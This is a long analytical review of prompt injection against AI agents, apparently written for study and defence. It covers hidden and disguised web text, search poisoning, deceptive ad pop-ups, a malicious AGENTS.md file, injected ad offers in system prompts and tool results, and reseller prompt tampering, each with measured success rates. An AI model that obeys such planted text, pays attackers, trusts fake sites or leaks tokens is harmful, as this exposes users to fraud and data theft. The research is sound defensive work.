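- **Disguised wording:** The author breaks up the text with invisible characters, swaps in look-alike letters from other alphabets, encodes it or translates it. A filter that searches for exact phrases will miss it, but a model may still understand it.

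A successful attack on an AI ad reviewer would have wider effects than one manipulated summary, because the approved advertisement could reach many people. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a reviewer in actual use. Its evidence shows that a scammer thought the attack worth trying, but it doesn't name an ad network that received this advertisement or show that an AI reviewer ever read the page.

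Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the injections it detected were in plain sight, for example in a page's footer, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of theirs as invisible to people. Part of the difference comes from injections in headers, but among those in ordinary page elements that Khodayari's group could still find and check, 2,703 were hidden and 236 visible. The two groups also collected their pages differently, and a few heavily copied templates could shift either figure. If Unit 42's figure is closer to the truth, a defence that only removes hidden text would miss more than a third of injections.

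### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections they had collected work. They drew a random sample of 100 different injections, each with a page where it had appeared, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer and counted an injection as successful if the model followed it instead of summarising the page.

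This happened in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. The form in which the model received the page made a large difference:

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot, an outline of the page as the browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

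Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the clues that each format preserves. Suppose a shop page hides instructions to a model in white text on a white background. If the model receives the HTML, it also receives the code that makes the text invisible, which is a clue because honest authors seldom hide instructions this way. Extracting the plain text removes that code. The instructions then follow the product description as if they were part of it, so the model has fewer signs that they are suspicious.

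Errors complicate the comparison because HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text. Some exceeded the model's input limit, so it produced no usable summary. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses. Plain text is still clearly the riskiest form, although small models, which obey most often, also failed more often than the others.

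The clues may not be the whole explanation, however. A snapshot can omit elements that the page's styling has removed from display, in which case the model is safe because it never receives the instruction. Text extraction normally drops headers and code comments too, so any injections there in the sample could not have worked on plain text. The success rate among injections that reached the model could therefore be higher than 3.9%.

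Plain text is short and takes little compute to process, so it is attractive for summaries and for document stores that a model searches. But an operator who converts pages to plain text before the model reads them may remove the signs that would help it recognise an injection.

The three smallest models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), obeyed most often, in 4.2% of trials overall and 8.0% of those with plain text. Medium models obeyed in 0.6% of trials and large ones in 1.2%. The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, obeyed in five of 800 trials. Too few injections succeeded outside the small group to rank the medium, large and closed models reliably.

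The closed models explicitly pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still complied, for instance by switching to German.

These low rates partly reflect weak attacks. About 99% of the injections in the collection just order the model to drop its task. Such plain commands also mostly failed in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, but text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded far more often. The results from live pages are therefore weak evidence of how models would handle attackers who had studied them. Khodayari and colleagues also tested only summaries. A model with tools could do more harm by obeying, and might obey more or less often in a longer task.

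### Search results as a delivery route

An injection has no effect until an agent reads it. An attacker who can't post on a popular site can try search poisoning, which is filling a page with keywords and other signals so that a search engine ranks it highly for a particular query. An agent that searches for that query then finds the page. Even on a reputable search engine, a high ranking doesn't guarantee that a page's author is honest.

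Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that used this method. Mascellino (2026) covered them for Infosecurity Magazine on 6 July under the same title.

In the first campaign, the attacker invented a Python library, a package of reusable code, and published a documentation site for it. The site appeared at the top of search results for the library's name. A coding agent looking for help with an error could open it and read, in text positioned off-screen, that the solution was to buy a developer licence for $3. The attacker repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a machine-readable description for search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents may give this data more weight than ordinary text. The site also let buyers pay in cryptocurrency, after which it displayed a fake licence key.

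The attacker made up the library's name, so few honest pages would compete for it, and ranking first in a search for it is not very impressive. But an agent or its user would have to come across the name before searching for it. The attacker's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, may have been meant to spread the name. It held ten projects linked to similar websites, including one with the library's name.

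The second campaign imitated DeBank, a real service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address with a different ending. The attacker filled the page's title and description with terms such as "DeBank Login" to raise its position in search results. The attacker also hid text on the page telling models that this was the official site and that they should rank it first.

Zscaler tested 26 models on each campaign. For the first, it built an agent that could browse and make payments in a closed environment with no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, though a real shopping agent might. The page's visible text also asked for payment, and Zscaler reports no test with the hidden text removed, so some of the four might have paid anyway.

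For the second campaign, Zscaler gave the models the contents of one or more pages and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared beside other sources but without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. Zscaler summarises this as two failures in 26 models, although each occurred under a different condition. No model accepted the fake when the real site was among the pages, but search poisoning can remove this protection by pushing the real site out of the results that an agent reads.

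Zscaler tested what the models did with the attackers' pages but did not measure how often an agent would find either site through an ordinary search. Its tests therefore cover only part of the risk to a user.

### Attempts without known outcomes

Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Signals Corps all sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to make the threat sound urgent. Unit 42 lists Palo Alto's products before its findings, and Zscaler ends with its own product's detection name for the pages. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising injections, although it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker. Zscaler calls its test results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", although the payments took place in a sandbox.

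The pages are real despite the companies' commercial interest. Unit 42 and Zscaler both published the addresses, so others can check them, and the Signals Corps count of 30 attempts in 217 million responses is hardly alarming. Google's incentives are more mixed. It sells AI agents as well as security services, so it has reasons both to warn about the threat and to reassure customers.

Several security companies may be describing overlapping groups of pages, so readers can also easily count the same attacker twice. The running blog in Unit 42's report is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the first campaign Zscaler describes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes findings from another company, Forcepoint, that include instructions for a PayPal transfer and a Stripe donation link, both very similar to cases Unit 42 reported. Forcepoint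 also found an injection, repeated on many sites, that looked like a test, possibly to learn which AI systems would respond before trying anything more harmful.

The greater difficulty is that these companies see the pages but rarely see what an agent did after reading one. Zscaler looked up the cryptocurrency account in its first campaign and found that it had received money, but the public record doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent it. The payments were also larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier frauds.

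The operator of an agent has better records, including the pages the agent read and the actions it took, but may not want to publicise a failure. The user may not notice one, since someone whose assistant recommends a spa has no obvious way of knowing that the recommendation came from an instruction on the spa's website. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that injections fail, and it gives the vendors no evidence that injections succeed.

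One recent claim comes closer to a live attack. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious file called AGENTS.md in a customer's downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with this name as instructions from the programmer. This one contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give an attacker access to the user's accounts. The company says it stopped the attack before any serious damage and later reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its researchers could not determine how the file reached the computer, but they assume the customer's browser downloaded it from a compromised website.

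## Can an ordinary advertisement steer a browsing agent?

Web archives leave out most advertisements, so the evidence on whether one can steer a web agent comes from experiments. The most direct is *AdInject* (2025), in which Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often agents would click an advertisement that an attacker could plausibly buy. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who measured data leaks in Atlas.)

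Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker more power than an advertiser has. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) got agents to click false pop-ups at 86% of the steps where one appeared. But their attacker knew the user's request and summarized it in the pop-up. The researchers also added the pop-up to the agent's view of the page, not to the page itself. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% in one setting and from 62.1% to 8.0% in another.

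### The AdInject experiment

Wang and colleagues put their attacker in roughly the position of an advertiser. The attacker knows nothing about the agent's model or its current task, and can't test attacks on the agent beforehand. The advertisement may contain only text, an image and a link. Real advertisements often include code as well, so some advertisers could do more than this attacker.

The researchers took 115 tasks from two benchmarks and ran each task three times. Seventy-two came from VisualWebArena, a set of imitation websites where an agent has to understand both text and pictures. The other 43 were browser tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents on a whole computer. Twenty-six of these took place on websites, such as finding information on a particular site, and 17 concerned the browser itself, such as adding a bookmark.

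The researchers wrote a simulated ad server rather than using an ad network. The server controlled the agent's browser and made it run a script on every new page. The script added an advertisement, modelled on the format of Google's display advertisements, as an ordinary page element, so it appeared in the accessibility tree as well as in screenshots. If the agent clicked, the researchers counted a success, the advertisement closed, and the agent carried on with its task on the same page.

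The advertisement displayed a message that it was blocking content the agent needed, with a button to close the advertisement. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o clicked in 93.5% of trials when it received both the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked in 66.7%. With the tree alone, the rates were 73% and 38%. On OSWorld, GPT-4o clicked in 78 to 96% of trials, depending on the type of task and the form in which it received the page. UI-TARS, a small model built to operate computers, clicked in only 22 to 24%, perhaps because it focuses better on its task.

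### Deception and commands

To find out why the advertisement worked, Wang and colleagues compared it with four others on VisualWebArena. The agents received the page's accessibility tree and a screenshot each time.

| Advertisement | GPT-4o clicked | Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to block needed content, with a button to close it | 93.5% | 66.7% |
| False virus warning | 20.8% | 1.4% |
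| Guess at the user's request, as in the earlier pop-up study | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Command to drop all earlier instructions and click | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary advertisement for coffee | 0% | 0% |

The coffee advertisement shows that the agents didn't click everything that appeared. The command also failed, although it was the most forceful of the five. It openly told the agent to abandon the user's task, which gives a model a clear reason to reject it. Nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on live pages are commands of this kind.

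The successful advertisement was disguised as a step in the task. An agent that was deceived would click to help the user, so the user's request and the attacker's did not conflict. This kind of deception is harder to train against than a command. A model can learn to ignore orders on web pages, but it can't ignore all information about how a page works, because real pages do have pop-ups it must close and forms it must fill in.

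However, the coffee advertisement had a button to learn more, whereas the deceptive one had a button to close it. An agent may close pop-ups routinely, without being persuaded by the text. The researchers didn't report testing an honest advertisement with a close button, so it is unclear how many of the clicks were due to the false claim.

Wang and colleagues tried to make their advertisement more relevant to the user's task without learning what the task was. They showed GPT-4o the homepage of the website where the advertisement would run and had it guess ten things a visitor might want to do, then rewrite the advertisement to mention them. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's click rate from 37.9% to 63.9% with the tree alone, and from 66.7% to 77.3% with a screenshot added. GPT-4o's own click rates rose by only six points and one point, respectively, because they were already high. A real advertiser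 could use this method, since advertisers can often choose the sites where they appear. However, the rewritten advertisement was also longer, and the researchers didn't test whether length alone would have raised the click rates.

Larger pop-ups drew more clicks, but only up to a point. When numbered labels marked the clickable elements on the screenshot, GPT-4o clicked a pop-up covering 8% of the screen in 94.0% of trials. Halving the pop-up's size reduced the rate to 38.0%, while enlarging it to 12% of the screen made almost no difference. GPT-4o also clicked in the usual positions for advertising, at a rate of 77.3% for banners and 81.0% for sidebars, although the sidebar figure includes some pop-ups, which the researchers used on pages without a sidebar.

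### Warning the agent

An operator's simplest defence is to warn the agent in its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested three warnings on GPT-4o, placing each in the system prompt or beside the user's task. The first, which told the agent to focus on its goal and ignore irrelevant content, had no measurable benefit in either position.

The second warning told the agent not to interact with advertisements. It still clicked in 92.6% of trials, even though the advertisement was identified as one in its own text. The agent may have treated closing an advertisement as a way of ignoring it. The third warning also told the agent not to click the specific button used in the attack. The agent clicked in 89.4% of trials when this warning was in the system prompt, but in 56.9% when it was beside the user's task.

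The most effective warning failed in more than half of all trials, even though it named the attacker's button. An operator would rarely know the attack so precisely, and an attacker could change the button's label.

Disclosure labels gave partial protection in the older pop-up study. When Zhang, Yu and Yang replaced the pop-up's "OK" with the word "advertisement", the click rate fell from 93.3% to 66.5% for an agent that worked from screenshots and from 91.8% to 77.9% for one that also had the page's outline. An ad network can require such a label, but an attacker who plants a pop-up by other means has no reason to include one.

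### From the simulation to real advertising

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent which receives this text in a prominent place will often click. They call AdInject a "real-world" attack, but a real attacker would first have to get the advertisement onto a page, and their simulated server skipped every check that an ad network might make, a limitation they acknowledge. A reviewer who had never heard of web agents could still reject the advertisement, because its false close button deceives people too. Criminals have got past such reviews before, for instance by replacing an advertisement after approval, but how often this one would get through is unknown. No published experiment appears to have delivered an attack of this kind to an agent through a live ad network.

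The measure of success is also generous, since it counts the first click. Wang and colleagues argue that this click is the critical step because the attacker controls the page that opens next, but they didn't test what an agent would do on that page. In their experiment, the agents often went on to finish their tasks. GPT-4o completed 45.8% of them with the advertisement present and 44.9% without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 45.4% with it and 33.3% without it, which suggests that these figures vary a good deal by chance.

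That recovery offers little reassurance because the advertisement closed after the click and left the agent where it was. A real advertisement would have taken the agent to another website. If the agent then returned and finished its task, the user would have no reason to suspect anything had happened.

### Advertisements inside frames

AdInject's advertisement was part of the page itself, whereas most real advertisements sit in a frame from another origin. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which examines how attackers might plant text in the data used to train models, reports that 75.9% of ad units became cross-origin frames when web pages loaded fully. The contents of these frames don't appear in the host page's text. Another 5.6% of ad units put text into the page, but none of that text came from an advertiser. Most of it was topic links that Google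 displays when no advertisement fills the space.

A program that reads only the host page's text would therefore miss almost all advertising. Many companies collect training data this way, but an agent in a browser can have wider access. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read the contents of cross-origin frames when they summarised a page or answered questions about it. Atlas without agent mode, Brave's Leo, Firefox's AI mode and Copilot in Edge did not. Copilot did not seem to detect that the test page contained a frame.

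Chrome's result is surprising because its agent is designed to hide frames that come from origins unrelated to the task. Google says a separate component decides which origins are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how this component judges relevance or how well it would resist manipulation by an attacker.

Screenshots weaken the protection further. A screenshot doesn't show which frame each pixel came from, so an agent that works from one sees an advertisement much as a person does, unless the browser blanks it out first. In AdInject's OSWorld tests, GPT-4o clicked the advertisement in 80% of browser tasks and 95% of website tasks when it received only a screenshot. Putting the same advertisement in a frame would not have changed what that agent saw. *MIRAGE* (2026) also attacks agents through pixels, using specially altered images in spaces such as ad slots. It dismisses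 attacks that need to change a page's HTML as largely impractical.

### Tests on newer agents

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, some much newer than those in AdInject, on nine imitation websites with names such as Walmart, Slack and YouTube. One of its five types of attack was an advertisement, in a promoted card or in the corner of the page, that offered the agent a shortcut or an assistant for its task. If the agent clicked, it saw a second message designed to make it do something the user hadn't requested, such as send a message or change an account setting.

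The researchers recorded clicks separately from completed attacks. An attack counted as complete only if a program found the unauthorised change still in place at the end of the trial. The agents received the accessibility tree and a screenshot, as in AdInject's main test. The attacking software revised its attempts based on earlier results.

| Model | Clicked the advertisement | Completed the attack |
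|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in this test evidently don't click at AdInject's high rates. Huang and colleagues used a different advertisement, so the comparison isn't exact, but they also tested pop-ups posing as a required security check, which are closer to AdInject's approach. GPT-6.1 Sol clicked these in 5.4% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2.3%.

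The zeros don't prove that the two models are immune. Each model went through 900 trials, divided among the five types of attack, so an attack that works once in several hundred attempts could easily have failed every time. Such an attack could still matter to an advertiser whose message appears on thousands of pages.

Both models were also vulnerable when Huang and colleagues put the attacker's instruction in a more trusted place, the user's own request. GPT-6.1 Sol completed the attack in 32.5% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 39.8%. The models' low rates for advertisements therefore seem to depend more on recognising that the text came from the page than on refusing the actions themselves.

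The older models' results cast doubt on AdInject's assumption that the first click is the hard part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked more often than any other model but completed the attack in only 8.3% of trials, so at most about one in seven of its clicks led to what the attacker wanted, compared with about half for GPT-4o. The test's design could have affected these figures, because the agents couldn't leave the imitation website. The advertisement therefore led to another page on the same site, whereas a real one usually leads to a site that the advertiser controls.

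### Small models and harmless-looking pop-ups

Many companies run small open models because they are cheap, but these models have not improved in the same way. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pop-ups that an attacker might deliver through an ad slot. The pop-ups looked like everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again or allow notifications. Their text revealed no harmful purpose, and the screen didn't show the address behind the button.

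An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, by requesting a file, typing into a fake sign-in page or granting a permission. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 89.3% of 540 runs when the agent had a screenshot and a list of the page's elements, and in 92.0% when it had only a screenshot. The researchers also tried three warning prompts from earlier studies. None reduced the success rate, and it rose by several percentage points with some of them.

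When the same researchers tested pop-ups that openly stated a malicious aim, several defences reduced the success rate to nearly zero. Those defences look for signs of an attack, which a routine sign-in notice doesn't contain. Attackers who adjusted their pop-ups to each defence succeeded even more often, and their pages also worked on two other fairly small models.

These rates probably exaggerate the danger on a working website. The page behind each pop-up was a picture of a site such as Amazon or the BBC, so an agent that ignored the pop-up could not continue its task. In the ANGLER experiment, which used working sites, Qwen3-VL clicked pop-ups in 69.2% of trials but completed the attack in only 8.0%. The two studies also define success differently, and granting a permission to an unfamiliar site takes fewer steps than many of ANGLER's attacks.

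A deceptive advertisement can steer an agent even when commands can't reach the part of the agent that makes decisions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before it looks at any page, so a page cannot add new actions. A separate model then reads the screen and reports what it shows. When the researchers placed deceptive notices in ad banners, this second model mistook them for part of the website, and the agent clicked on the advertisement while correctly following its original plan.

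### Influence without an instruction

An honest advertisement can also influence an agent if it is relevant. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) placed advertisements on a page of hotel listings. In the basic version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each clicked banners 59 times, OpenAI's Operator 47 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29 times. Claude also acknowledged the banner in 80% of runs. AdInject's coffee advertisement probably got no clicks because none of the tasks involved coffee. For an agent looking for a hotel, clicking a hotel advertisement may simply be part of the task.

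Labelling an advertisement can reduce its influence on a browsing agent. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites studies in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". The effect was weaker when the agent was told in its system prompt that it worked for a booking platform, so a label may protect users less when the operator earns money from the sale.

Advertisers might also exploit an agent's caution. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) invented a substance and added a truthful statement to a product listing saying that the product did not contain it. An agent that looked up the substance would find text, also invented, linking it to a serious illness. The agent might then rank competing products lower because their listings didn't rule the substance out.

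They tested this on lists of seven items, including cosmetics, job postings and rental homes, and recorded how often the altered item reached the top two. On most types of listing, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the altered item higher than they otherwise would. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models generally left it where it was or ranked it lower. The statement had little effect without the search result. The researchers supplied that result themselves, so they didn't show that a real search engine would find an attacker's pages. But in a separate test, many of the models searched for the unfamiliar name without being asked, and the Claude models did so most consistently.

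The model looks up an unfamiliar word and tries to protect the user from harm, as its developers intended. Strictly speaking, this is not prompt injection, because the model follows no instruction in the listing or the search result. A filter that searches outside content for instructions would therefore find nothing to remove.

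## What happens when an ad network's text enters a chatbot's prompt?

A web agent comes across advertisements on pages that someone else built. A chatbot's operator may also add advertisements deliberately, for instance to fund access for users without a subscription. How much power this gives an advertiser depends mainly on whether the model reads the advertisement and which role label the advertisement has.

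| | Beside the answer | Woven into the answer | In a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The advertiser or its agency | The advertiser, with instructions from the operator on how to use it | The advertiser; the ad network's software attaches it to a tool's output |
| Role label | None, because the model doesn't read it | Often system | Tool |
| What the model can do next | Nothing in response to the advertisement | Write the answer and its links, and use any tools the application has | Carry on with its task, using any tools it has |
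| Who could notice an injection | Ad reviewers, and users who read the advertisement | The network's reviewers, and the operator if it keeps the prompts | The network's reviewers, and the company running the agent if it keeps tool results |

### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in several more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription.

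The advertiser supplies a title, a short text, images and a link to a landing page. OpenAI's ad software selects an advertisement by comparing this material with the topic of the conversation and taking advertisers' bids into account, then displays it under the finished answer, labelled as sponsored. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that this software is separate from the chat model and that "by default, ChatGPT can't see the ads shown to you." Therefore, if an advertiser wrote an instruction in the title, only the user would read it at this point.

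The exception is a menu option called "Ask ChatGPT", which adds the advertisement to the model's prompt so the user can ask about it. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence these answers, but doesn't explain which role label the advertiser's text carries or whether the model also receives the landing page. ChatGPT can also refer back to the conversation in later chats if the user has switched on that setting. No published attack appears to have used this route, and an attack would require the user to choose the option.

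Other models read the advertisement before any user does. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) describes a review in which language models and other classifiers check advertisements and landing pages and pass some cases to people. An injection could target this review, as someone tried to do elsewhere with the "military glasses" page. The policies forbid advertisers from hiding content from reviewers or evading enforcement, which would cover such an attempt, but no rule specifically addresses text written to direct a model.

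OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, also requires them to let OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search crawler, crawl their landing pages. A landing page could therefore reach the chat model as a search result and pose the same risk as any other web page.

The evidence that OpenAI keeps advertisements out of the prompt is the company's own description of its systems. If this separation works as described, it is strong protection, because ordinary software can leave an advertisement out of the prompt without relying on the model's judgement. The separation doesn't make the advertisement less persuasive. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people trust chatbots with personal questions, so an advertisement next to a chatbot's advice is likely to influence them more than the same one seen while browsing.

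Developers of smaller applications can buy a similar arrangement. AgentAds, a software package, sends the user's question and the first 300 characters of the answer to an auction, then adds the winning advertisement after the model finishes writing. If no advertisement arrives within 50 milliseconds, the user receives the answer without one.

The model can still receive this advertisement one turn later, because a chat application resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If the developer saves the answer with the advertisement attached, the model receives the advertiser's words as part of its own previous message. This risk follows from how chat applications work, and no one appears to have demonstrated it as an attack. A developer can avoid it by saving the answer and the advertisement separately.

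### Advertisements woven into the answer

In the second approach, the model mentions the advertiser in its answer, so the application has to choose an advertiser before or while the model writes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge such answers, surveys several types of auction. In one, each advertiser has its own language model, and the advertiser's bid determines how much that model influences each token of the answer.

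Other auctions use retrieval. The system turns the user's question and every advertisement into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It keeps the advertisements closest to the question, and in some versions a language model then ranks them by relevance. That model reads text from advertisers who haven't won the auction. An advertiser might therefore be able to raise its ranking by including an instruction to the model in its advertisement, and win with a lower bid. This risk also follows from the design, and no attack is known.

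*LERA* (2026) describes a retrieval-based auction and includes the prompt used once an advertiser has won. The application inserts the advertiser's name and description, and the prompt tells the model to continue the answer for up to three sentences, mention the advertiser naturally and name no other brands. The description comes at the end of this instruction, and nothing in the prompt tells the model to treat it only as information. *LERA* notes that the operator can add a new advertiser without retraining the model, simply by adding a description. That description could also contain an injected instruction.

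Companies already sell this kind of advertising. ZeroClick has raised $55 million to build an ad platform for AI applications. *In-AI Advertising*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with ZeroClick founder Ryan Hudson, describes the product as "paid context". In ZeroClick's developer guide, *Woven Offers*, the application extracts keywords from the user's message and sends them to ZeroClick, which returns a few offers. An offer can contain a title, a subtitle, a longer text, a call to action, a brand, a price and a link. The developer then puts the offers in the system prompt with instructions on how to use them.

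The guide's simplest method copies every field into the prompt. For developers who want a more readable prompt, ZeroClick suggests a second method that omits the subtitle and the longer text. This also leaves less room for an injection, although ZeroClick doesn't present it as a security measure.

ZeroClick provides four sample sets of instructions. One has the model list the offers under a separate heading as sponsored recommendations. Another has it mix them with its own suggestions in a single list, and a third limits it to the offers. The fourth requires the model to include some offers even if they have little to do with the question, by finding "a creative connection". None of the samples tells the model to ignore instructions inside an offer. ZeroClick may screen offers before it sends them, but a developer who follows the guide relies entirely on that screening.

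Affinity's *AI Search with Sponsored Text Weaving* describes a similar product built on OpenRTB, a standard format for automated ad auctions. It is designed to work with the buying platforms and exchanges that already handle web advertising, so the text may pass through several companies. Advertisers can supply a brand name of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 300, and three selling points. These limits rule out long injections, but a 300-character description can hold two or three sentences of instructions.

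Affinity also advises operators to have the model avoid the words "sponsored", "ad" and "paid" in its answer. The application instead marks the mention with a gentle background colour, which users may easily miss. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with personalised advertising to study how people perceive it. *LLMAdBench* reports a 2025 finding that users often fail to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes prefer answers with undisclosed advertising. Someone who doesn't notice an advertisement is unlikely to notice that an injection has changed it.

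### A prompt with four authors

Suppose a company runs an assistant for runners and adds offers to its system prompt, as ZeroClick's guide recommends. A user asks for the cheapest waterproof trail shoes, and the assistant fetches a page from a review site. The model's prompt now contains text by four authors:

| Author | Text | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Rules for the assistant, including how to present offers | System |
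| Advertiser | An offer for a pair of shoes, ending with a sentence that tells assistants to leave out cheaper brands | System |
| User | The request for the cheapest shoes | User |
| Review site | A test of ten pairs, with prices | Tool |

The operator's program pasted the advertiser's sentence into the system message, which gives it the same label as the operator's rules. The sentence conflicts with the user's request, and the instruction hierarchy ranks system text above user text, so the model's training may favour the advertiser. If the review site had published the same sentence, it would have arrived as tool output, and the same training would have given the model a reason to ignore it.

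The model has other clues besides the label. The offer sits in a block marked as offers, so a capable model may recognise that a sentence about rival brands doesn't belong there. But placement can matter a great deal, as Huang and colleagues found when they moved the attacker's instruction from an advertisement to the user's request. They didn't test the system prompt, and no one appears to have published an experiment that sent an injected offer to a working chatbot through ZeroClick, Affinity or a similar network. The harm from the wrong label documented in ZeroClick's guide is therefore still a prediction.

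If the assistant only writes text, it could give a biased answer or a misleading link. If it can also look up the user's orders or change a delivery address, an injected offer could contain instructions to do so.

### Advertisements in tool results

An advertisement can also enter the prompt through a tool that has another purpose, such as a flight search. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company that publishes MCP tools can earn money from Lulu Ads, whose software adds a small field to a tool's result. The field contains the label "Sponsored", a sentence from the advertiser and a link. The publisher receives 70% of what the advertiser pays when a user clicks and then completes a purchase or similar action. With one command, the publisher can add the field to every tool on its server, including tools it creates later.

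This arrangement gives the advertiser's text a more suitable role label than a system prompt does. Lulu Ads' software on the publisher's server also sets the word "Sponsored", so an advertiser can't remove it. The company promises "0 prompt injections, by design" because it never tells the model to display the advertisement. But that promise covers the format, and the advertiser still writes the sentence inside it. If that sentence contained an instruction, the main obstacle would be Lulu's quality check, which requires every advertisement to score at least 70.

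Lulu Ads tested how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, responds to its advertisements. When the advertisement arrived without any real tool output, the model called it a suspected prompt injection and warned the user in all three runs. When it came with a complete tool result, the model mentioned it as an ordinary advertisement in all three. Three runs is a very small sample, and the company sells the product it tested. Still, the advertisement was harmless in both cases, which suggests that the model's response depended on the surrounding content as well as the advertisement's text. An attacker's advertisement would normally arrive with a genuine tool result, so it might not trigger the same warning. Lulu didn't report a test with a malicious advertisement.

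The agent that reads the result may be able to edit files, run commands or send messages. The company that runs the agent may not know that the tool carries advertising, since the tool's publisher chose to include it.

Ad networks can use tools to collect information too. ZeroClick offers a tool that a model calls when it detects that a user may want to buy something, and the company builds a profile of the user from these calls. The information goes to ZeroClick, not to individual advertisers. But if the network turns dishonest or someone takes over its servers, an assistant with this tool, access to private data, and advertisers' text in its prompt meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

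### A dishonest intermediary

Contracts between ad companies offer limited protection against this. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* require an intermediary to guarantee that it has the advertiser's authority to submit a campaign. This guarantee makes someone responsible for the advertisement, but a company can't keep it after losing control of its servers.

*Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes "advertisement embedding attacks". The attacker is a company that resells access to models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, or a hacker who has taken over such a company. The user's message passes through the reseller's server, where the attacker adds instructions and a list of material to promote. The model's provider receives all of this as the user's message. The user sees only the answer, which may contain an advertisement or a false claim.

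Guo and colleagues demonstrated this on Gemini 2.5 with a list of planted answers. In their published example, the model gave the planted answer to all six questions, including one that named a gambling site as the best source of investment advice. They reported no success rate over repeated trials, and the demonstration did not involve an ad network. The result is less surprising because users are allowed to ask a model for wrong answers, for instance as part of a game. The model could not distinguish this request from a user's because the attacker's text was labelled as someone else's, as in the running shoes example.

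A malicious reseller doesn't need the model to produce the advertisement, because the reseller can edit the answer before passing it to the user. Adding text to the prompt mainly helps the advertisement fit the conversation. Guo and colleagues propose a defensive prompt that tells the model to reject requests to promote products. They say it works against this attack but give no measurements, and it couldn't stop a reseller from editing the answer afterwards.

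They also describe a second attack, in which someone retrains an open model on promotional answers and publishes the altered version. After an hour of training on one consumer graphics card, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 reproduced almost all of the promotional answers. The attacker changes the model rather than its prompt, so this is not prompt injection.

Guo and colleagues call these attacks increasingly common and say they first saw criminals distributing altered models that promoted gambling sites. They cite a 2023 article about a model altered to spread fake news, which is weak support for the claim.

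### Persuasion, bias and injection

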